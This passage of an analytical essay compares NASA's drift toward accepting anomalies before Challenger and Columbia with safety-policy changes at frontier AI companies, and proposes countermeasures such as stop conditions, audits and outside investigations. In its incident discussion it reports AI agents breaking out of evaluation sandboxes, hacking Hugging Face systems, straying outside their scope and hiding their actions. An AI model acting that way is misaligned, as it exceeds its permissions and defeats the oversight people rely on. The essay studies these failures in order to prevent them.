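### Changes since October 2026

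On October 19 Anthropic removed a goal for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters from the roadmap that accompanies its policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had met the goal almost three months early. Someone who saw only the current roadmap might record the missing goal as a loosening, but the archive keeps the original wording and the reason for the removal.

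Ten days later OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should now work out what people intend instead of following instructions literally. This might stop an agent from exploiting a badly worded task, but it might also give the agent more room to decide that a restriction was not meant seriously. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether the change tightened or relaxed the rules. Its cause is also unclear, because it followed the Hugging Face breach but also resembled a rival's approach.

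OpenAI's product announcements can show signs of both learning and drift within a week. Its *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a release for cybersecurity agents, on November 5 and Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on November 9.

The hardest case came on November 30, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had taken voluntary steps to slow down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the first stage of training its next one from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

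Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. So Anthropic tightened its practice without the new safety information that the test requires for learning. But Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Someone coding this case could count that as a safety finding, even though Amodei did not give it as the cause.

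Commercial motives are also hard to rule out. Anthropic had gone public on November 19. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on news of the delay, when it was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. But Anthropic could not have known how investors would react, and Mathur notes that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up half its lead.

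The delay also shows that a company can act more cautiously even as it loosens its written rules. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause, partly because rivals would not wait, and in November it slowed down anyway. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he names no event that would require it to stop. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its policy required, and later management could return to normal speed without breaking any rule.

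### How much seven cases can show

| Change | Direction | Reason given | Just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker still | Looser | A careless rival would limit what its safeguards achieve | More laboratories building frontier models |
| February 2026: Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Looser | Two years of lessons; rivals would not wait | Rivals advancing quickly |
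| July 2026: OpenAI divides its preparedness work | Disputed | Streamlining | Hugging Face breach; planned share sale |
| August 2026: OpenAI pauses training | Tighter | The breach; Astra's cyber capability | The same two findings |
| August 2026: Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations | Tighter | Better alignment and security | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| September 2026: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tighter | The model strayed outside its scope | Internal tests |
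| November 2026: Anthropic delays its next model | Tighter | A higher standard before training | Its share sale; 18,000 security fixes |

Six of these changes have a fairly clear direction, with four tightening the rules and two loosening them. If Amodei's account of the November delay is right, three of the tightenings and neither of the loosenings followed a particular safety finding. This is only weak evidence that the companies loosen rules with rivals in mind and tighten them when they learn of a danger, because three findings distributed at random among the six changes would miss both loosenings one time in five.

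If a coder counts the 18,000 security fixes as a finding behind the November delay, that chance falls to one in 15, so the result depends too heavily on a single debatable entry. The cases are also not independent, because the August and September tightenings all resulted from the same few months of incidents.

Another weakness is that the seven cases were included because they made news. Anthropic had issued eight versions of its policy by the end of May 2026, four of them since late February, and the table includes only one. A fair count would cover every revision, including routine ones. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for 3.0, perhaps because so much of the document changed, so coders have to compare the most important revision by hand.

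Barkett and colleagues suggest adding former employees' accounts to the same timeline. They say several people who left the laboratories, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders of OpenAI, describe standards eroding as one release after another did no visible harm. These accounts could help with the fourth condition, which policy documents usually don't cover. However, people who resign over safety are probably not typical of their colleagues, and the statements that Barkett and colleagues cite from Kokotajlo and Saunders date from 2024.

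### Hindsight and the choice of disasters

Knowing about the Hugging Face breach makes it easy to see warnings in earlier documents. For example, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in April 2025, and 15 months later its responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping an evaluation that had escaped its sandbox. But nobody has shown that the drills would have covered such an escape, and OpenAI said it was replacing them with continuous testing, which could easily have been the better choice.

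Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by giving coders only the information available on the day of each revision, and by writing down predictions before the next one. Hindsight can also mislead in the companies' favour, since a relaxed rule that has not yet led to an accident is easy to describe as learning.

A related objection is that researchers built the theory from disasters. Organizations that tolerated an anomaly for 20 years without trouble rarely face a public inquiry. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

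Suppose organizations relax 1,000 safety rules, 10 of these changes end in disaster, and investigators find production pressure behind all 10. If pressure was also behind 900 of the 990 harmless changes, then about 1.1 percent of the changes made under pressure ended in disaster, compared with 1 percent of all changes. If pressure was behind only 90 of the harmless changes, the rate under pressure was 10 percent. Investigators can't determine which is true by studying only the 10 disasters.

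This objection is strong against predictions of an AI catastrophe based on the resemblance to NASA. It is weaker against the claim that a particular company has drifted, because drift is a change in what the company accepts and doesn't require an accident. Policy revisions are useful because companies publish them whether or not anything goes wrong, so a complete set would include the harmless cases that histories of disasters leave out.

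### Missing standards and open discussion of risk

The objection to the analogy that AI companies have no settled standard to deviate from is weaker than it was a few years ago. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the companies' policies share, including commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the right precautions are ready. A company that drops a pledge to pause therefore departs from what other companies had also promised.

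There are legal standards too. OpenAI has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI notes that companies' frameworks served as a foundation for such laws. A company that loosens its policy now may therefore fall short of a legal standard that its earlier policy helped to inspire.

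The objection still holds in a narrower form. Engineers could measure O-ring erosion to a thousandth of an inch, but Barkett and colleagues concede that with AI it is often unclear whether a behaviour is an anomaly at all. OpenAI also says the detailed safeguards in its framework are illustrative, not a definitive list. A missing safeguard therefore gives an investigator reason to question the company, but is not in itself a breach.

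The remaining objection is that AI developers discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA did. They employ large safety teams, and some of their leaders warn the public about their own products. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough, and that for some laboratories, talking about safety is part of their brand.

OpenAI's record supports that reply. On July 1, a member of its technical staff gave a public talk about models breaking out of their machines, while its own agents were doing that. But openness makes some difference, because outsiders can check OpenAI's decisions against a written framework and Anthropic's against an archive of old goals, whereas the public saw NASA's waivers only after seven people had died. Awareness is evidence against drift when it leads a company to make a sacrifice it could have avoided, as OpenAI did when it gave up the October release.

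### Evidence that would count against drift

The strongest evidence against drift would be a company becoming stricter after harmless near misses that no outsider knew about. Internal records could show this. If a laboratory had 40 harmless sandbox escapes in a year and stopped at least as large a share of those runs in December as in January, its tolerance had not grown. Refused requests for exceptions would also be evidence, especially in the weeks before a planned release.

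Relaxing a rule looks like learning if the company said beforehand which result would make it keep the old rule, then ran a test that could have produced that result. The evidence of learning is more convincing if the company later restored a relaxed rule when new evidence turned out worse than expected. Drifting organizations can also tighten rules, but they seldom reverse a convenient change unless an accident forces them to.

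Anthropic's delay will provide a small test of this kind. The company says it postponed training to meet a higher standard of safety and security. A company that is learning would wait longer if it had not met that standard by January. If Anthropic starts anyway because the six weeks are over, it will have treated the standard as a start date, and an investigator should look closely at its stated reasons.

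## Measures that can stop the drift, and what they cost

NASA also became stricter after the Challenger accident. It redesigned the booster joint, waited 32 months before flying again, and set up a headquarters office to monitor safety. It then flew 87 missions without a major accident. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch.

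The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit it, so the first strike was an anomaly, as the first O-ring erosion had been. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains how NASA came to accept foam strikes. Foam mostly damaged heat-resistant tiles, which technicians already expected to replace between flights, so managers came to regard it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, from the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia. Managers had listed earlier losses from that part as in-flight anomalies, but they classified this one as an "action", a lower status. They set the deadline for a fix after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

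As the Board reconstructs it, NASA reasoned that the piece was large and had done damage, but without serious consequences. That meets the fourth of the five conditions more clearly than most of the O-ring decisions do. At the next readiness review, managers restated their earlier assessments, and at Columbia's review nobody discussed the October strike. After foam hit Columbia, the chair of the mission management team looked up the argument for flying and called it "lousy" in an email.

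According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, so the chapter's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. But readers can accept the lower status and the postponed deadlines as facts without accepting the theory.

### Why the reforms after Challenger faded

After Challenger, NASA began to label anomalies "out-of-family" if they were new and "in-family" if they resembled earlier ones, so that the new ones would get more attention. This reform helped to hide the problem of foam strikes, which got less attention once they were considered in-family.

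Other reforms lost their substance while the offices and meetings remained. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shuttle managers bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the safety staff's jobs depended on the program they oversaw. One official held four overlapping safety roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. NASA had cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. The mission management team had stopped meeting daily during flights, although regulations required daily meetings.

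No safety staff took part in the Challenger teleconference because nobody thought to call them. Safety staff did attend the important meetings during Columbia's flight, but they "simply listened and concurred".

The Board blamed budget cuts, pressure to build the International Space Station on schedule, and the transfer of work to contractors. It also noted that the reforms had made people more confident, because they took so many changes as proof that the shuttle was safe. It expected the same thing to happen again, warning that NASA's energy after Columbia "will inevitably dissipate over time". Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, reports that NASA had to carry out 15 of the Board's 29 recommendations before the shuttle could fly again. The Board made the other 14, longer-term recommendations because it did not trust NASA to fly safely for more than a few years on renewed vigilance alone.

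A good countermeasure should therefore still work after people have stopped worrying. The measures below are listed roughly in the order an organization could adopt them, starting with those it can introduce by changing a form.

### Exceptions that expire

By 2003 the shuttle program was tracking 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 could cause the loss of the vehicle and crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that more than 36 percent of the waivers, at least 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years, so these exceptions had in effect become the baseline.

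An expiry date on a permission interrupts this step. The permission ends on that date unless somebody renews it with evidence newer than the last approval. Many of NASA's hazard reports would have failed this test. The Board found some in which NASA accepted a risk "based on experience from previous flights", which is the reasoning the rule has to exclude.

The evidence that limiting waivers stops the drift is indirect. The US Navy started SUBSAFE, a program to prevent flooding in submarines, two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE grants few waivers, and a program manager can't adapt a requirement without approval from two other organizations. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended SUBSAFE as a model, but the program also has better training and more stable funding than NASA had, so nobody can say how much of its success comes from limiting waivers.

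Expiry dates fail when people can move them as easily as NASA moved the deadline for the foam repair. When an exception expires, the work it allowed must stop by default. If the furniture maker's exception for a supplier without delivery records lapses after 30 days, the agent should lose the ability to pay that supplier, and a clerk should have to make the payments by hand. The extra work gives somebody a reason to get the records fixed.

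Reviews also take time. If an engineer needed one day per waiver, reviewing all 3,233 every year would have kept about 13 engineers busy full-time. An organization that can't spare that many people will probably start renewing exceptions without reading them, so it would do better to limit how many can be open at once.

### Stop conditions fixed in advance

After foam hit Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the pictures. A stop condition reverses this burden of proof. It specifies an observable event after which work stops until somebody shows that continuing is safe, so nobody has to justify delaying the schedule.

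After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced a rule for its most severe alerts, such as an agent violating a critical security boundary. These alerts now page security and research staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

This rule would probably have changed the decision of June 27. That alert was correct, because the agents had broken their isolation. But the responders could have called it a false positive because a hacking test was running. The rule works only if "false positive" means that the agent stayed within its limits, not that there was an innocent explanation for why it left them.

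The rule may already have failed once. If California's complaint is right about September 20, OpenAI detected an escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. OpenAI may have rated that alert below the most severe level. The 30-minute limit then wouldn't have applied, and the problem would have been the rating. In October 2002, NASA's managers similarly avoided declaring a formal anomaly by choosing a milder category.

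A fast agent can also do a lot in half an hour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. OpenAI is building tools that stop an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. Automatic shutdown doesn't rely on a tired person who might explain the alert away. However, it gives more power to whoever sets the alert threshold, and a company could raise that threshold after a quiet period, as it could with any other limit.

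The main drawback of monitoring is false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves an escape, and a monitor catches nine escapes in ten but also flags 1 percent of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs it will raise about 109 alerts, of which nine are real. Responders will learn that about 11 alerts in 12 are false, and they may then dismiss the real ones too. The company should improve the monitor or investigate alerts faster. If it only tells people to take every alert seriously, they will probably stop doing so eventually.

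### Authority to halt

Someone must still be willing to apply a stop condition, and a product's managers are poorly suited to this because they are accountable for its schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements and decide on every waiver.

It pointed to organizations that already worked this way. In the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, the people who set technical requirements are separate from those who manage cost and schedule. The program had run for over 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the formula for clean records, this rules out a rate above about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years. The Aerospace Corporation is a research centre that checks rockets for the US Air Force, and it must confirm in a formal letter that each rocket is ready. Those rockets failed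 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches.

These records are impressive, but the Board chose the organizations because they had done well, which is the reverse of building a theory from disasters. Other organizations may have failed despite having independent safety authorities. The Air Force and commercial customers may also have used different rockets, so independent checking may not explain the whole difference.

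An independent authority is of little use if it knows too little about what it oversees. The Board observed that NASA's safety staff had to argue against people who almost always had more information and could do their own analysis. An authority that can't run its own tests will tend to agree with whoever can. An independent authority can also be too strict, because it doesn't suffer from the delays it causes.

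OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one. These should be different people. Any on-call responder should be able to stop a run, since an unnecessary pause usually does little harm. A restart should need approval from someone outside the team who knows about earlier incidents. A separate approver who knew what staff had seen in May and June would have had a reason to refuse the July 7 restart.

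OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. The leadership also decides when to release models, so the final decision to halt is not fully separate from the pressure to release.

### Written answers to dissent

Leon Ray's memos about the booster joint apparently never got a reply. A rule that managers must answer serious objections in writing before a launch or release would have forced somebody to explain in 1978 why the joint was acceptable. Such a rule interrupts structural secrecy, because an answered objection is harder to drop from a summary. Because the answers are written before the outcome is known, they also provide evidence of why people went ahead. If OpenAI's executives had answered in writing the two employees who reportedly warned them about poor monitoring, an investigator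 could now see whether the executives relied on the release date or on earlier successful tests.

The Navy's nuclear program, again the best example, insists on hearing minority opinions. When there are none, its leaders tell managers they must look for the weaknesses themselves. During Columbia's flight, managers cancelled one request for pictures and apologized to the Defense Department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels". Engineers at NASA's Langley centre discussed the danger by email without telling the shuttle's managers. One explanation they later gave was that people "need to stick to their expertise".

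This measure works only if somebody objects. Booster engineers had left a record of growing concern before Challenger, but the Board found no similar record about foam before Columbia. When everyone accepts an anomaly, managers have no objections to answer. Even when somebody does object, managers can reply "concern noted, risk accepted" every time. To make this harder, the objector could state which test result would settle the matter, and the manager would then have to order the test or explain why it is unnecessary.

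Answering every complaint would take too long, so a company could require answers only to objections that describe a specific harm. Each quarter, an employee outside the project could read a few of the answers to check whether they address the objections.

### Random audits of approved actions

The measures so far begin with a known problem. An audit can find breaches nobody has noticed by properly examining each action in a random sample of those approved by a person or an automatic check. This keeps an organization from treating a lack of reported breaches as proof of safety.

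The audit sample has to come from all approved actions. NASA's problem database included only the foam strikes that managers had declared in-flight anomalies, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board said this masked the full trend. A company that audits only the actions its monitor flagged would make the same mistake.

A company should audit more of the actions that could do the most damage. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which 50 are harmful errors. A random audit of 100 actions has about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one error. If all 50 errors are among the 500 actions that change customers' accounts, a random audit of 100 of those 500 would find about ten. The company should still check a few of the other 9,500, because it could be wrong about where the errors are.

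Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is the strongest evidence that AI approvals need auditing, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands and no one could have learned this from the approval records alone. Auditors can miss things too. If they can see that a colleague approved an action, they may assume it was fine, so the company should hide the earlier decision. If they find nothing for months, they may stop reading carefully, and only planted errors will show this. OpenAI is applying a similar idea to its security software by adding tripwires and automated probes that test whether its controls still work.

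### Reporting near misses without blame

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, hit the mountain and killed all 92 people aboard.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach everyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names from the reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

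The number of accidents the system has prevented is hard to measure because flying became safer for many reasons over the same decades. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, since reporting is voluntary. Near misses are certainly common. Newswise relays a finding that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights.

Anonymity alone doesn't ensure that concerns are heard. NASA had an anonymous reporting system before the Columbia accident, and the Board still found that staff had trouble getting dissenting opinions up the hierarchy. ISHN, a magazine for safety professionals, warns that people stop reporting when they see no result, and suggests showing them a result within about a day. A reporting system may do more harm than good if nobody reads the reports, because managers can point to it as proof that they are listening.

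People also have to recognize a near miss before they can report it. In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), Dillon and colleagues expected people to look more closely at how a success came about if their organization emphasized safety. Anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions fit this idea. Reporting of near misses rose with the strength of the safety climate and the importance of the project, and each factor strengthened the other's effect.

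Records like these can't show whether people recognized more near misses or were only more willing to report them, so the researchers ran laboratory experiments. In these, emphasizing safety more and raising the stakes each made people more likely to tell a near miss from a success. The researchers concluded that organizations can help people recognize near misses with messages that stress safety.

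Messages about safety take little effort to send, but employees notice when leaders' actions contradict them. NASA's leaders talked about safety while they cut safety staff, and the Board thought the cuts sent the stronger signal. If an executive praises caution and then rewards only the team that released on time, the praise would probably do little good.

In *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), Madsen suggests a more direct defence against drift. He advises airlines to look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts because they happen often. A company with an AI agent could do this by comparing this year's log with last year's and asking which new entries would have caused alarm a year ago.

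AI companies need confidential reports mainly about what people do, such as switching off a noisy monitor or approving 50 actions without reading them, since software can log agents' actions automatically. The reports have to be confidential because an employee who could lose her job for admitting such things will keep quiet.

### Outside investigators

An organization that has drifted will judge its incidents by its new standard, but an outside reviewer can apply the old one and check whether a repair addressed the cause of the incident.

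METR wants AI companies to log serious misbehaviour by their agents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases. The investigators would try to find out whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would fix it. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents at four companies, including sandbox escapes and attempts by agents to hide what they had done.

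Outside investigators would need far more access than they usually get. METR proposes that they be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. METR's own six-day investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this proposal.

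Outside investigators have weaknesses too. The National Academies warn that hindsight bias can distort their judgement. Organizations can also ignore their recommendations. In 1986, 1990 and 2000, outside bodies told NASA to make its safety staff more independent, but it never fully did. ISHN, citing the New York Times, reports that even after the Columbia accident NASA rejected outside experts' more thorough solutions to the foam problem and chose a cheaper one. Large pieces of foam fell from the tank again when Discovery launched in 2005. NASA effectively grounded the fleet even though Discovery came home safely, so it had at least stopped treating foam loss as a maintenance issue.

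In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An evaluator who is there every day could see an alert like the one of June 27 as it happened, instead of reconstructing it two months later. But daily contact could also lead evaluators to accept what the company's staff accept. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board worried that NASA's quality inspectors would become too "familiar" with the programs they worked beside. Rotating the evaluators every few months would reduce this risk. They also need access to incident tickets and requests for exceptions, and the right to publish their findings without the company's approval.

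### What companies must report by law

Legal duties matter because companies can withdraw their pledges. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on January 1, 2026. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but they don't have to tell the public. KQED says the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. On that reading, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach.

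The act also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. So internal use is not exempt, but an ordinary near miss, such as a sandbox escape that does no harm, generally does not have to be reported.

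The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay, but the act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so a near miss does not count. As The Next Web noted, the duties also don't cover an unreleased model like the one that did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already public, so OpenAI may have had to report what that model did.

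New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Faster reports help in an emergency, but they do little to stop drift if earlier, harmless incidents stay private.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has called for a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Meanwhile, American states have used their existing powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents.

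However, public disclosure of every near miss could discourage companies from looking for them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses the company's own records of more than 80 losses of control as evidence. A company that looks less carefully has fewer incidents to disclose, so lawyers might reasonably advise companies to stop looking. A confidential reporting system like the one in aviation would reduce this problem. Companies would report near misses to a body that can't punish them and that publishes the lessons without names. They would still have to report serious harm to a regulator.

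### Which checks are worth their cost

Delay is the most visible drawback. OpenAI said that its work after the breach came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". But a company also has to count the delays that earlier stops could prevent. If each precautionary stop takes one day and one in 20 prevents a 30-day shutdown, 20 stops take 20 days and save 30. If only one in 100 does, 100 stops take 100 days and save 30, so the company loses 70 days and should look for a quicker check. Nobody knows the ratio for AI agents, and a company can only estimate it by recording what each stop found.

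Adding more checks can make each one weaker. NASA's readiness review required signatures from all the responsible parties, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this in effect made no one accountable. Each signer can assume that someone else has read the analysis, so one named reviewer with enough time to read it is often better than several who sign in a hurry.

A check that has not changed a decision for a year might be unnecessary, or reviewers might be doing it without thinking. The company can find out by planting a problem the check should catch. If the reviewers catch it, the company can consider doing the check less often, using the kind of calculation that justified reducing invoice review. If they miss it, the check was giving false reassurance, and the company needs to repair or replace it.

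Which measures are worth adopting depends on what could go wrong. The furniture maker can make its exceptions expire, let any clerk switch off the agent, and audit a sample of payments every month. This would take perhaps a few days of work. It doesn't need outside investigators for a duplicate payment of $6,200. A laboratory that runs 1,200 agents with hacking skills can harm people who never agreed to the risk, so it has much less reason to object to the price of an independent investigation.
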